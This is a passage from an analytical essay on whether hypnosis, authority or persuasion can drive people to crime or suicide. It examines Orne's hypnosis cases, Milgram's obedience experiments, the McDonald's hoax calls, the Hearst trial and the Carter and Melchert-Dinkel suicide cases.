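By 1972 Orne was more confident than his earlier analysis justified. He wrote that every legal case he had reviewed involved a long and intense relationship that was enough by itself to explain what happened. In 1962, however, he had said that the relationship did not seem to explain the shooting. He also wrote in 1972 that nobody can be hypnotised without being aware of it, which would rule out much of Kröner's account, but his article gives no new evidence about the schoolteacher. The shooting is too poorly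 documented to prove that hypnosis can make people hurt themselves, but Orne never really explained it.

### The argument from rarity

Orne also made an argument that did not depend on the details of any case. Hypnotising a responsive person takes little skill, and anyone can learn how from a book. Mediums, mind readers and quacks already knew the techniques and had a reputation for dishonesty. If hypnosis could turn people into criminal tools, the police should have come across a fair number of cases. Yet in 1960 Orne counted only three documented cases in 25 years, even though the supposed powers of hypnotists were well known to the public.

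Courts before 1900 had seen many more allegations, but Orne did not trust them. In 1879 a dentist in Rouen named Lévy went to prison for ten years for assaulting a girl in a "magnetic sleep" while her mother was in the room and noticed nothing. The case reminded Orne of a witchcraft trial. He also left out a notorious Swedish affair from 1936 because the reports were too confused to assess.

*The Influence of Hypnosis on Criminal Liability* (2009), a note in a South African law journal, mentions two more cases. One is a 1984 report of a reckless remark that led to a bank robbery after hypnosis. In the other, a court acquitted a Mme Sauter of attempted murder and inciting murder after the blame fell on a fortune teller. According to the note, these cases share a weakness with the German and Danish ones, because the evidence comes from hypnotists who questioned the subject afterwards.

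One objection is that a competent criminal would not get caught. He would tell his subject to forget the hypnosis, and the police would arrest the subject and close the case. Two of the three cases partly support this. Hardrup did not name Nielsen until almost a year after the murders, and the schoolteacher went to prison without suspecting his neighbour. The neighbour might have stayed undiscovered if he had kept quiet.

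This objection also weakens Orne's observation that every known case involved a long, intense relationship. Police look first at friends and lovers. Nielsen, for example, had shared a cell with Hardrup and owned the getaway bicycle. A stranger who hypnotised someone once and left town would be far harder to trace. So most known cases would involve close relationships even if some hypnotists had successfully used strangers.

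But even if the hypnotists themselves went undetected, the police would have kept arresting people with no motive and no record who could not explain what they had done, and somebody would probably have noticed a pattern. If investigators recognised only one hypnotic crime in a hundred, three known cases would mean about three hundred in a quarter of a century, which is still very few compared with ordinary robberies and murders. Rarity is therefore good evidence against the idea that hypnosis gives anyone who learns it easy and reliable control over strangers, but much weaker evidence that no hypnotist has ever succeeded.

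Criminals might also have avoided hypnosis because it offers little advantage over ordinary deceit, which is close to what Orne believed. A swindler who can win a lonely person's trust can usually get the money by lying. That would explain why such cases are rare.

It is also unclear how separate the hypnosis was from the relationship. In 1960 Orne wrote that in all three cases the intense relationship came before the hypnosis. In 1962 he wrote more cautiously that the relationship had either existed already or developed alongside the hypnosis. The later version fits the facts better, since the Heidelberg woman met her healer as a stranger on a train. Hypnotic sessions may bring two people very close, as hours of confiding or praying together can. If so, comparing a hypnotised person with an equally close friend would miss part of the effect of hypnosis. The contact in these cases lasted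 for years, so they resemble the long chatbot exchanges in recent lawsuits more than a single command from a stranger.

### Orne against Watkins

In 1972 Orne compared the role of hypnosis in the Danish and Heidelberg cases to that of a few drinks or pressure from friends. He accepted that agreeing to hypnosis might eventually bring two people closer and so make some requests easier to grant. He thought the false perceptions and memories that hypnotists create mostly helped people justify what they were doing, rather than causing them to do it.

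Watkins, who had got a hypnotised soldier to attack an officer during the war, took the other side in the same journal issue. According to Orne, Watkins argued that a hypnotist can give someone such a false picture of reality that a terrible act seems perfectly acceptable. Orne replied, as he usually did, that he doubted the deception is ever complete.

Orne's answer works well against a single session in which a hypnotist calls a gun a cigarette lighter. It works less well for Hardrup, whose false beliefs concerned spirits, damnation and a political mission. He could see the bank, the cashier and the pistol clearly and still think he had to use the pistol. Watkins was right that a false picture of the world can lead someone to do what he would otherwise refuse. But people also acquire beliefs like Hardrup's from preachers, lovers and political leaders, so his case supports the power of long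 persuasion more than any special power of hypnosis.

Watkins also worried that if Orne's view led courts to assume that hypnosis could not cause a crime, a hypnotist who used someone else to commit one might escape punishment. Orne replied that the hypnotist would be guilty as an accomplice anyway, so a court need not decide how hypnosis works. Nielsen's life sentence suggests that Orne was right about the punishment, although the Danish court did mention hypnosis.

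Oddly, Watkins ended by saying that it might be best for hypnotists to believe they could not cause such acts. Orne agreed, and extended the advice to judges and the public. He argued that if everyone believed hypnotised people were not responsible for their actions, hypnosis would become a better, and so more dangerous, excuse. He compared this to witchcraft, which has terrible effects in societies that believe in it.

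### Hypnosis as a criminal defence

American law has gone some way towards the rule that Orne feared, but the California Supreme Court avoided the question in *People v. Ebanks* (1897). It held that the testimony about hypnotism in that case was clearly inadmissible. Justice McFarland, with two colleagues agreeing, added that this applied only to the testimony on offer. He left for a later case whether a defendant could bring evidence that he had committed the act in a hypnotic condition. *Ebanks* is therefore a poor authority for the claim that courts have rejected hypnosis as a defence.

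The Model Penal Code, a set of criminal laws that the American Law Institute drafted for states to adopt, does answer it. Criminal liability normally requires a voluntary act, and section 2.01 lists movements that do not count as voluntary, including reflexes, convulsions, movements during sleep, and anything a person does during hypnosis or because of a hypnotic suggestion. According to *The Influence of Hypnosis on Criminal Liability*, the drafters thought that hypnotised people were too dependent and helpless to be guilty. The note names Montana, Kentucky and New York as states that followed the Code, and cites several American courts that have accepted in principle that someone acting involuntarily under hypnosis could have a defence.

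This rule assumes that hypnosis takes away control. Some theorists agree, regarding hypnosis as a special state in which actions are involuntary, while others think that hypnotised people act voluntarily but feel as if they do not. The legal scholar Deborah Denno traces the Code's position to psychoanalytic writing from the 1940s to the 1960s, when psychoanalysis was especially influential. The legal scholar Paul Robinson objects that nobody has conclusively shown such acts to be involuntary. He and two colleagues also criticise the Code for granting a complete defence regardless of how badly hypnosis had impaired the particular person.

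Hardrup's robbery is hard to compare to a convulsion, because he dressed for it, cycled to the bank, asked for the money and escaped. Brouardel's objection that an automaton could not have rented Bompard's flat also applies to him. Yet under the Code, a jury that believed Reiter would have had to treat the robbery as involuntary, while a jury that believed Orne could have convicted Hardrup. The Danish court locked up both Hardrup and Nielsen, so it never had to choose between Reiter's view and Orne's.

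## Obedience without hypnosis: Milgram's laboratory and the restaurant telephone hoaxes

Nielsen spent years winning his hold over Hardrup. Between August 1961 and May 1962, the American psychologist Stanley Milgram got strangers to do something that looked like torture, without hypnosis and in a single session each.

Milgram recruited members of the public, mostly men, for what he told them was a study of memory at Yale University. Each volunteer met a man who seemed to be another volunteer but worked for Milgram. A rigged draw always made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the other man the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached electrodes to him. The teacher sat at a machine with a row of switches that went from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Each time the learner answered wrong, the teacher had to give him a shock one step stronger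 than the last.

The shocks were fake, but the learner acted as if they hurt. He complained, then screamed and begged the experimenter to stop, and eventually went silent. Whenever the teacher hesitated, the experimenter told him to carry on. In the baseline version, where the teacher could hear but not see the learner, 25 of 40 people went all the way to 450 volts.

According to Orne, forty psychiatrists had guessed that about one person in a thousand would do so. They had only a description to go on, so, like Rowland's 42 visitors, they didn't get the reassurance that an experimenter's instructions can give.

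### Twenty-three versions

Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment, and in most of them the majority of participants refused at some point. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the 21 versions in which obeying meant going to 450 volts, and found that 323 of the 740 participants, or 43.6 per cent, did so. Milgram nevertheless described his chief finding as "the extreme willingness of adults to go to almost any lengths" when an authority commands it (quoted in Nestar Russell, *Stanley Milgram's Obedience to Authority "Relationship" Condition*, 2014).

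| What the teacher faced | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, audible (baseline) | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the next room, never cries out | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Another person gives the shocks while the teacher reads the questions | 37 of 40 |
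| Two fellow teachers defy the experimenter | 4 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers urge him to obey | 29 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and can be reached by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 4 of 20 |
| Teacher chooses the shock level himself | 1 of 40 |
| Learner mentions heart trouble, at Yale | 26 of 40 |
| The same, at Yale, with different actors | 20 of 40 |
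| The same, in a dingy office in Bridgeport | 19 of 40 |

The version in which teachers chose the shock level comes close to an added-influence test. The laboratory, the machine and the mistakes were the same, but without instructions to go higher, only one person in 40 reached 450 volts. Very few of the volunteers therefore wanted to give strong shocks, and the experimenter's instructions made a large difference. This is a clearer result than anyone got from hypnosis, though it doesn't explain why the instructions worked.

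People obeyed much less often once the experimenter had left the room. Only 9 of 40 teachers went to the end when he gave instructions by telephone, and 15 did when he left a recording. These teachers had already met him and seen his laboratory, so we might expect even fewer people to obey a stranger on the telephone.

The shabby office in Bridgeport seems to have mattered less than textbooks often suggest. Nineteen people went to the end there, compared with 26 at Yale. But 20 went to the end when Milgram repeated the Yale version with different actors. A change of actors or chance, rather than Yale's prestige, could therefore account for the whole gap, and Haslam and colleagues found no reliable effect of the setting. Even in Bridgeport, though, the teachers thought they were helping a scientist.

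Other people strongly influenced whether participants obeyed. Only 4 out of 40 went to the end when two fellow teachers refused to continue, while 29 did when the fellow teachers pushed for obedience, only slightly more than in the baseline. Participants also stopped sooner when they were close to the learner, and almost all continued when somebody else gave the shocks.

Milgram designed many of these versions as he went along and tested only 20 or 40 people in each, so small differences between them mean little, but the largest are too big to dismiss.

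### Did they believe the shocks were real?

Orne and Holland (1968), in *On the Ecological Validity of Laboratory Deceptions*, saw the same problem of demand characteristics in Milgram's experiments that Orne had found in the snake and acid studies. If the teachers assumed that Yale would not let a man die during a memory test, they had not agreed to kill anyone.

In a questionnaire Milgram sent out afterwards, 56 per cent of participants said they had fully believed that the learner was getting painful shocks, and another 24 per cent said they had some doubts but thought he probably was. Gina Perry, one of the researchers behind *Meta-Milgram*, later found an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata in the archives. It showed that in most versions of the experiment, people who fully believed in the shocks had given weaker ones than people who had doubts.

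Murata's analysis supports Orne, but people who have gone to 450 volts have an obvious motive to remember doubting that the shocks were real. Only 3 out of 20 teachers went to the end when the person in the chair was a friend or relative, but this result is also hard to interpret. They may have cared more about him, or they may have been less likely to suspect that he was acting.

The experimenter also gave teachers more reassurance than Milgram's published accounts suggest. He was supposed to use four standard prods, but the tapes show that he often went beyond them. *'The last possible resort'* (Gibson, 2013) describes a forgotten prod in which the experimenter left the room, supposedly to check that the learner was willing to go on. A teacher who then continued had some reason to think the learner had agreed.

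Many of the teachers were visibly distressed, but this cannot show how many of them believed the shocks were real, because people can be distressed by something they know is fake. Slater, Antley and colleagues repeated the procedure with a computer-generated woman as the learner in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (2006). All the participants knew that she was not real, yet those who could see and hear her tended to react as if she were.

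### Orders or a shared cause

In *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* (2012), the psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher dispute a different part of Milgram's story, the idea that people conform blindly. They argue that the teachers carried on because they identified with the experimenter and believed in his scientific work, an explanation they call "engaged followership".

They and a colleague had asked social psychologists and students to rate how much each of 15 versions of the experiment would make a teacher identify with the experimenter or with the learner. Obedience tended to be higher in the versions where the raters expected teachers to identify with the experimenter. This fits their theory, but the raters were guessing at the feelings of people they had never met, and some of the psychologists may already have known Milgram's results.

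The first prod was a polite request to continue, and the fourth and last was a statement that the teacher had no other choice. When the psychologist Jerry Burger partly repeated the experiment in a study published in 2009, nobody continued after hearing the fourth prod. If people simply obeyed orders, the most explicit order should have worked best. However, only people who had already resisted three prods heard the fourth, so they were the least likely to obey anything.

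Burger stopped his experiment at 150 volts for ethical reasons. About 70 per cent of his participants were ready to go further, somewhat fewer than in Milgram's baseline. Grzyb and Dolinski's Polish study, *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), also stopped at 150 volts, and 36 of the 40 people in its standard condition got that far. The researchers expected participants to obey less after teaching the learner the material, and the results partly confirmed this.

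These replications make it hard to dismiss Milgram's results as peculiar to the early 1960s. They cannot show how many people today would go to 450 volts. They also do not settle what participants believe, because people who volunteer for a study now have at least as much reason as Milgram's volunteers did to trust that it is safe.

According to *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026), historical research suggests that Milgram adjusted his procedure until it produced high compliance. His baseline is therefore a poor estimate of how obedient people are in general. It does show how much compliance someone can get after refining a procedure through trial and error, which a person with bad intentions could also do. Russell (2024) concludes that the experiments were highly unethical but remain methodologically valid.

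Blind obedience is the explanation that fits the evidence worst, because teachers usually stopped when the experimenter left, when two experimenters disagreed or when others refused. Trust in the experimenter explains more. Some teachers probably trusted him to keep the learner safe, and others probably trusted him to have a good enough reason for hurting the learner. Milgram's data cannot show how many teachers belonged to each group, and some may not have known themselves. Either kind of trust would be dangerous if the person giving the instructions did not deserve it.

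### The call to Mount Washington

On 9 April 2004 a man telephoned a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, and told the assistant manager, Donna Summers, that he was a police officer. He was calling from a supermarket pay phone in Florida. The Kentucky Court of Appeals' *McDonald's Corporation v. Louise Ogborn, Donna J. Summers, and Kim Dockery* (2009) describes what happened over the next three hours or more.

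The caller said that an employee had stolen a purse or wallet, and gave a description that Summers thought matched Louise Ogborn, who was 18 and had just finished her shift. On his instructions, Summers told Ogborn that her managers could search her in the office or the police could arrest her and search her at the station. Ogborn agreed to be searched in the office. The caller then had her take off her clothes a little at a time, and Summers carried them out of the room along with her phone. Another assistant manager, Kim Dockery, gave her an apron to cover herself and went back to work.

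It was a busy Friday evening and Summers was needed at the counter, so the caller asked for a male employee to watch Ogborn. Summers brought in a cook, Jason Bradley. Bradley talked to the caller for several minutes, told Summers in strong language that this was unacceptable and walked out, but did nothing more to stop it.

The caller then asked Summers whether she was married. She said she was engaged, and he told her to send for her fiancé, Walter Nix, who did not work there. Nix stayed in the office for nearly two hours. Following the caller's instructions, he made Ogborn perform humiliating acts, hit her and finally sexually assaulted her. She objected throughout and asked for her clothes and permission to leave.

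After Nix left, Summers asked a maintenance man, Thomas Simms, to take over. He also refused, and he and several other employees decided the call was a fraud. ABC News' *Strip-Search Case Closed?* (2006) adds that Summers then rang her own manager, Lisa Siddons, who had been asleep. The caller had claimed all along to have Siddons on another line, and Summers could have checked this at the start of the evening by ringing her.

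### More than seventy calls

The caller, or callers, had been doing this for about ten years. The Kentucky Court of Appeals counted more than thirty successful hoaxes at McDonald's restaurants alone between 1994 and 2004. According to *The Vault*, a local television report by WHAS11, detectives put the total at 70 or more strip searches in as many as 30 states. These counts may be too low, because Nation's Restaurant News reported that a judge in Ogborn's lawsuit had penalised McDonald's for disclosing four other hoaxes late.

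In January 2003, a man who called an Applebee's restaurant in Iowa posed as a regional manager rather than a police officer, and got an assistant manager to search a waitress for 90 minutes. Boing Boing's *Obedience To Authority at fast food joints* (2005) quotes an investigation by the Louisville *Courier-Journal*, which found that the man had called collect, so the restaurant paid for the call. The assistant manager had read a company memo about such hoaxes a month earlier, but later told police he had forgotten it.

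This case suggests that the Kentucky court was slightly optimistic when it said the evidence supported a finding that proper training or a warning would have prevented the hoaxes from succeeding. McDonald's had a manual stating that no genuine police force would ask staff to conduct such a search, but none of the Mount Washington employees whom ABC News interviewed remembered seeing it. Proper training would probably have helped more than a page in a manual, though the memo at Applebee's shows that knowing about the hoax was not always enough to prevent it.

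### Outcomes in court

Nix pleaded guilty to charges including sexual abuse and unlawful imprisonment, and got five years in prison. Summers lost her job, and she got probation after entering an Alford plea. A defendant who enters this plea does not admit guilt but accepts that the evidence is strong enough for a conviction. Prosecutors nationwide charged at least 13 people who had carried out searches on the caller's instructions, and courts convicted seven of them, according to the *Courier-Journal*.

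Nobody was convicted of making the calls. Detectives traced the phone card used in the Kentucky call to a Walmart in Florida and arrested a prison guard they identified from the store's security video. He denied the charges, and his lawyer argued that buying a card did not prove he had made a call. The prosecution had no recording of the caller's voice and no witness who had seen him make a call. The jury acquitted him in 2006. ABC News reported that there had been no known hoax calls to fast food restaurants since his arrest in June 2004, but the publicity could also have scared off the real caller.

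Ogborn sued McDonald's, and a jury awarded her about $6.1 million. It also awarded Summers $1.1 million, because the company had known about the hoaxes and had not warned her. The Kentucky Court of Appeals upheld Ogborn's award in full but cut Summers's punitive damages from $1 million to $400,000. McDonald's dropped a further appeal and settled with Ogborn in 2010, according to Insurance Journal (2010). In a similar case from Hinesville, Georgia, the Eleventh Circuit held in *Vanessa Catalano v. McDonald's Corporation* (2006) that the company was not liable, partly because it had handed over the premises to a franchise owner.

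### Borrowed authority

The hoaxes pass the added-influence test more convincingly than any of the hypnosis cases. Nothing suggests that Summers would have stripped and detained an employee that Friday without the call, and Nix would not even have been at the restaurant. Dozens of managers who did not know each other did similar things after similar calls. The harm was also real, so the usual objection to experiments does not apply.

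Some people still described the calls in the language of hypnosis. At the guard's trial, Nix testified that he felt the caller "had control of his mind". An Ohio judge who acquitted another manager wrote that everyone the caller had duped "fell under the spell of a voice on the telephone". But the caller did not need a trance, because he had lied about who he was. A lawyer who had defended 30 franchises told the *Courier-Journal* that every manager he interviewed had believed they were helping the police.

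The caller was a stranger to everyone in the restaurant, but he used existing relationships. McDonald's had trained its staff to cooperate with the police, so he first invoked police authority. Summers then passed his orders on to Ogborn, who told ABC News that she had trusted her manager to do what was right. Nix came because his fiancée asked him to. The caller could exploit within minutes the kind of trust that Hardrup's friend had taken years to build.

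The caller's words affected the people in the office differently. Summers and Nix acted on a lie and could have hung up. Ogborn faced ordinary coercion. McDonald's argued that she had stayed voluntarily to clear her name, but the Kentucky Court of Appeals disagreed. She had no clothes, thought the door was locked, and was under threat of arrest, and somebody always stood between her and the door.

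Orne's account of the laboratory also fits Summers quite well. Like the students in Sydney, she trusted the man giving the instructions, but he was only pretending to be a police officer. A criminal can therefore exploit the same trust that makes experiments a poor guide to real crimes.

Trust explains Nix's behavior less well. A search for a stolen purse might seem to justify making someone empty her pockets, and perhaps undress, but it cannot justify a sexual assault. The caller had led up to the assault in small steps, much as Milgram's switches rose by 15 volts at a time, and each step may have made the next seem less strange. Nix may also have partly wanted to do some of what the caller told him. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and both may be true.

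The experts in Ogborn's case agreed that such hoaxes work because people have a strong instinct to obey perceived authority. This is too general to explain why Bradley and Simms refused, when they were two of only four people known to have received the caller's instructions over the phone that evening. In Milgram's laboratory, seeing two others refuse stopped most people. Bradley's refusal had no such effect, because he left and the caller asked for somebody else.

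The caller could also try another restaurant. According to the legal blog Overlawyered, he would ring dozens of them until he found someone who believed him. Nobody knows how many managers hung up, since they had little reason to report a strange call that had come to nothing. The same 70 searches could have resulted from persuading half the managers in 140 calls or one in a hundred in 7,000 calls.

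## Blame for the persuaded and the persuader: the Hearst and Carter trials

In the restaurant hoaxes, courts convicted only people who had obeyed the caller. Of two better-known American trials, one dealt with a listener's guilt and the other with a speaker's. In 1976 a jury convicted Patricia Hearst, who said her kidnappers had made her rob a bank. In 2017 a judge convicted Michelle Carter, who had urged her boyfriend to kill himself.

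### From kidnapping to bank robbery

Hearst, a granddaughter of the newspaper publisher William Randolph Hearst, was 19 when the Symbionese Liberation Army (SLA) kidnapped her in California on 4 February 1974. The SLA was a small armed group of self-declared revolutionaries. On 15 April she joined its members in robbing the Hibernia Bank in San Francisco, and the FBI arrested her in September 1975.

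Nobody disputed that Hearst had been in the bank. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that later heard her case, summarised her testimony in *United States v. Hearst* (1977). She testified that SLA members had abused her physically and sexually, interrogated her at length and made her record messages telling her family that she had become a revolutionary. She said they then threatened to kill her unless she took part in the robbery and read out a revolutionary speech there.

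Her behaviour a month later was harder to explain. She was waiting in a truck outside a Los Angeles sporting goods shop when a clerk caught her companion William Harris shoplifting. She fired an automatic rifle at the shop, and Harris got away. The same day, she and two SLA members stole a van and kidnapped its owner, Thomas Matthews. He testified that she had a chance to escape or give him a message while the others were outside the van, but did neither.

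Hearst said that she had fired because she was afraid of the SLA. She testified that by then the group had convinced her that it would kill her if she ran away, and that the FBI wanted to kill her too. If that is true, words helped keep her captive, because she believed she could not safely turn to the authorities if she escaped. But she had good reason to believe the threat, since it came from armed people who had already kidnapped her.

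### Where the brainwashing defence came from

The journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" into English in 1950, and people soon used it to explain why some American prisoners in the Korean War had cooperated with their Chinese captors. The psychiatrist Robert Lifton and the psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed returning prisoners. In Hong Kong, Lifton also interviewed Westerners and Chinese people who had been through "thought reform", a programme of group study, confession and self-criticism. Schein called the process "coercive persuasion", by which he meant intense persuasion of people who cannot leave.

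Neither of them described a secret technique for taking over a mind. The captors controlled what prisoners heard, turned them against one another and rewarded cooperation. Many prisoners cooperated to some extent, but few became Communists, and only 21 Americans refused to go home after the war. Another psychiatrist, Louis Jolyon West, studied airmen who had made false confessions and attributed the confessions to exhaustion, fear and dependence on their captors. This research offers little support for the idea that words alone can change people's loyalties, because the men studied were captive and often hungry and frightened.

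West thought Hearst might be a similar case. Before the trial, he told TIME in *Was She Brainwashed?* that a small group can profoundly affect someone's behaviour once it becomes their only link to the rest of the world.

### What the experts told the jury

American law has no general defence of brainwashing comparable to the Model Penal Code's rule on hypnosis. Hearst's lawyers also rejected an insanity defence, so for the robbery they relied on *duress*, which excuses people who commit a crime under threat of immediate death or serious injury and have no reasonable way to escape. Once Hearst offered evidence of duress, the government had to disprove it.

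In *United States v. Hearst* (1976), the government asked the US District Court for the Northern District of California to exclude Hearst's psychiatric evidence, but the court refused. West, Lifton and Orne testified for the defence. Orne had spent years working out how to detect people faking hypnosis, and said he had found no sign that Hearst was faking.

West had first examined her as one of four experts the judge appointed to assess whether she was fit for trial. TIME's *Battle over Patty's Mind* reports that he interviewed her for 23 hours and wrote a 135-page report with the psychologist Margaret Singer. He concluded that her captors had influenced her so thoroughly that she had no choice but to go along with the robbery, and called this "a classic example of 'coercive persuasion.'" He believed she had to get the SLA to accept her or it would kill her.

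The prosecution's psychiatrists, Joel Fort and Harry Kozol, said Hearst had robbed the bank willingly. Kozol portrayed her as a rebel looking for a cause. The prosecutor David Bancroft tried to show that West was on the family's side. West admitted writing Hearst's parents a sympathetic letter before her arrest, but according to TIME, the cross-examination did little damage to his testimony.

The duress defence suits a captive who still wants to refuse but is too frightened to do so. A captive who has been converted may no longer want to refuse, and will look willing to any witness, which is closer to what people usually mean by brainwashing. Hearst's lawyers used duress to explain the robbery and psychological coercion to explain what she did afterwards. Arens (1983), in *Psychiatric Credibility in the Patricia Hearst Case*, attributes the guilty verdict to the conflict between these two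 theories rather than to any lack of credibility in the experts.

This conflict made the Los Angeles shooting especially damaging. If Hearst's lawyers said she had fired out of fear, the jury could ask why she had not driven away. Arguing that the SLA had changed her loyalties meant admitting that she had been on its side a month after the robbery, and perhaps during it.

Her lawyers also argued that the robbery had made her a fugitive, so she might have helped the SLA willingly in May even if the group had forced her to rob the bank in April. The Ninth Circuit called this "highly speculative". The argument seems plausible enough, since a woman wanted for armed robbery has fewer places to go. But the judges only had to decide whether the jury could hear about the Los Angeles shooting, which was clearly relevant to whether she had been a captive or a member.

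Hearst also refused to answer most questions about the year before her arrest. She invoked her right against self-incrimination 42 times in front of the jury, which probably hurt her defense.

### The verdict and the pardon

The jury found Hearst guilty, and the court sentenced her to seven years in prison. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction. President Jimmy Carter commuted her sentence in 1979, after she had served about 22 months, and President Bill Clinton pardoned her in 2001. Neither act of clemency was a finding that the SLA had brainwashed her.

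The experts and lawyers disagreed about what the verdict showed. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, West (1976) blamed public hostility, the jury's lack of imagination, the evidence about later events and the prosecution's success in keeping important facts from the jurors. Bancroft replied that a psychiatrist should treat an adverse verdict as a sign that he might be wrong. The writer Diane Johnson answered that an expert has no reason to change his mind because a jury does not believe him. Bancroft and Johnson each have a point. West had an explanation for every part of his defeat, which should make readers a little suspicious. But the jury had to decide whether the government had disproved duress in one robbery, and its verdict is very weak evidence of whether coercive persuasion exists.

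Hearst would almost certainly not have robbed the Hibernia Bank that April if the SLA had not kidnapped her in February, so the kidnapping as a whole easily passes the added-influence test. But the test cannot show what the SLA's speeches and lectures added, because no comparable person heard them while free to leave. Her case is evidence about what captivity, violence and talk can do together, so it would be a poor precedent for judging the threat from a machine that can only talk.

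### Michelle Carter and Conrad Roy

Carter had no physical power over Conrad Roy. She was 17 and he was 18, and they lived in different Massachusetts towns and rarely met. They talked by text and telephone, often about his depression. Roy had attempted suicide several times since 2012, and each time he had stopped or sought help.

At first Carter tried to get Conrad Roy treatment. In June 2014, when she was about to enter a hospital for an eating disorder, she asked him to come too, but he refused. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019) describes how, in her messages, she then helped him plan his suicide, told him that his family would accept it, and scolded him whenever he put it off. She also got him to promise to do it, and threatened to get him help if he didn't.

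On 12 July 2014 Roy began a suicide attempt, alone in his truck in a car park. He and Carter had two unrecorded phone calls around that time, each lasting more than forty minutes. Two months after his death, Carter texted a friend that Roy had become scared and got out of the truck, and that she had told him to get back in, which he did.

### The order to return to the truck

Carter chose a trial without a jury, so Judge Lawrence Moniz decided the case. He found that her behaviour from 30 June to 12 July had been reckless, but that the prosecution had not proved it caused Roy's death. Roy had done the research, made the preparations, picked the place and started the attempt himself.

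In the judge's view, Roy broke this "chain of self-causation" when he got out of the truck, just as he had abandoned his earlier attempts. Carter then told him to go back, although she knew how dangerous the truck was and how afraid he was. Because she had put him in danger, she also had a duty to take reasonable steps to help him escape it. She did not call the police or his family, or tell him to leave the truck. Moniz found her guilty of involuntary manslaughter, which in Massachusetts requires reckless conduct that causes a death, but not an intent to kill. She received a 15-month prison sentence.

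Moniz said it was irrelevant that Roy might have killed himself on another day. He cited an 1816 Massachusetts case in which a prisoner was charged with murder for urging the man in the next cell to kill himself about six hours before his public execution. The jury acquitted the prisoner, but the judge had told it that persuading someone to commit suicide can be murder. Moniz's rule is sensible for deciding guilt, because ending a life even a few hours early is serious. It also narrows the added-influence test to whether Roy would have gone back into the truck that evening without Carter's order. His earlier attempts suggest that he might well have stayed out.

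Roy's earlier attempts are about the nearest thing to a comparison in any of these court cases. He had repeatedly come close to killing himself and turned back, and he died on the one occasion when somebody reportedly told him to carry on. The comparison is rough, because people who survive several attempts sometimes die in a later one without any encouragement.

The evidence that Carter ordered Roy to go back is also weaker than the verdict suggests, because it comes from her own text. On the evening he died, she texted two friends about a call in which he did not answer her, but the messages quoted by the court do not mention her telling him to go back. She was also an unreliable witness, since two days before his death she had told friends he was missing while she was still in contact with him. Prosecutors argued that she wanted attention.

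The judge looked for other evidence to support her statements. Photographs of the truck fitted her description of the noise on the telephone, but this shows only that she had been listening. The high court held that Massachusetts law requires only some independent evidence that a confessed crime really happened, and that there was plenty. She had little obvious reason to invent something that could send her to prison. She probably did give the order, but nobody knows exactly what she said or how Roy replied.

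### Did Carter overpower his will?

The case reached the Massachusetts high court twice. In 2016 Carter argued that words could never overcome a person's will to live, and so could never cause a suicide. The judges disagreed, saying Carter's words could have done so because she had pressured him constantly, he was fragile, and she was on the phone with him as he was dying.

After the trial, Carter pointed out that Judge Moniz had not expressly found her words coercive. The court replied in 2019 that his finding on causation "includes the concept of coercion, in the sense of overpowering the victim's will".

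This goes further than the evidence. Roy's return to the truck suggests that he did what Carter told him, but people often do what they are told when they could have refused. He had already refused to go to hospital when she urged him to, and he put off his suicide for days while she pressed him to go through with it. Brouardel had similarly said that Gabrielle Bompard followed the suggestion she liked better. Carter's words seem to have had most effect when Roy was frightened and undecided, and when they supported something he already half wanted. That would be a large and terrible influence, but it is not evidence that she could have persuaded a young man with no thoughts of suicide to kill himself.

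On free speech, the court held that the state was punishing reckless words that had caused a death, not words alone. The First Amendment to the US Constitution does not protect speech that is an essential part of a crime, and the crime here was manslaughter, which people usually commit without speech. The judges added that their ruling did not cover general discussion of suicide, or conversations with a terminally ill adult about the end of life. *When The AI Says To Kill* (McHugh, 2026) reports that Jay Edelson, a lawyer suing OpenAI over a teenager's suicide, cites Carter's conviction to counter the company's free speech defence.

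### Encouraging and assisting in Minnesota

Minnesota's courts set a different limit on a persuader's liability. William Melchert-Dinkel, of Faribault, Minnesota, visited websites about suicide and pretended to be a suicidal young nurse. He offered sympathy and claimed that he would soon die too. Two people he wrote to killed themselves: Mark Drybrough, a 32-year-old Englishman, in 2005, and Nadia Kajouji, a 19-year-old in Canada, in 2008.

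Minnesota law made it a crime to advise, encourage or assist someone in taking their own life. In *State of Minnesota v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the state's Supreme Court struck out "advises" and "encourages" because they covered too much protected speech, including support for a point of view. It kept "assists", which it defined as giving a particular person what they need to commit suicide. Words alone can meet that definition if they are instructions.

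Minnesota had argued, as Massachusetts later did, that this speech was part of a crime. The Minnesota judges replied that suicide was legal, and that the speech could not count as part of a crime when the only crime was the speech itself. Massachusetts could answer this better because it charged Carter with manslaughter, an offence that does not mention speech. But in both states the defendant acted only through words, apart from Carter's failure to get help.

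Justice Alan Page agreed with striking the two words but dissented on the third. He thought assisting required a concrete act, such as supplying materials, and worried that the majority's definition might make it a crime to publish certain books. The majority answered that the law covered only speech aimed at a particular individual.

The trial judge then convicted Melchert-Dinkel of assisting Drybrough's suicide and attempting to assist Kajouji's. In *State of Minnesota v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2015), the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the first conviction because he had given Drybrough detailed instructions. It reversed the second because he had given Kajouji mainly encouragement and comfort. She already had her own plan and kept to it, although he repeatedly tried to persuade her to change it.

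The result is an odd measure of influence. Melchert-Dinkel's false identity and promise to die with Kajouji were clearly manipulative, but Minnesota could not punish him for them. His instructions to Drybrough were a crime, although they may have added little, since Drybrough had asked for such information and had also received some from someone else. The appeals court said that Melchert-Dinkel's help did not have to be the only cause. His guilt depended mainly on the kind of help he had given, not on whether Drybrough would have died without it.

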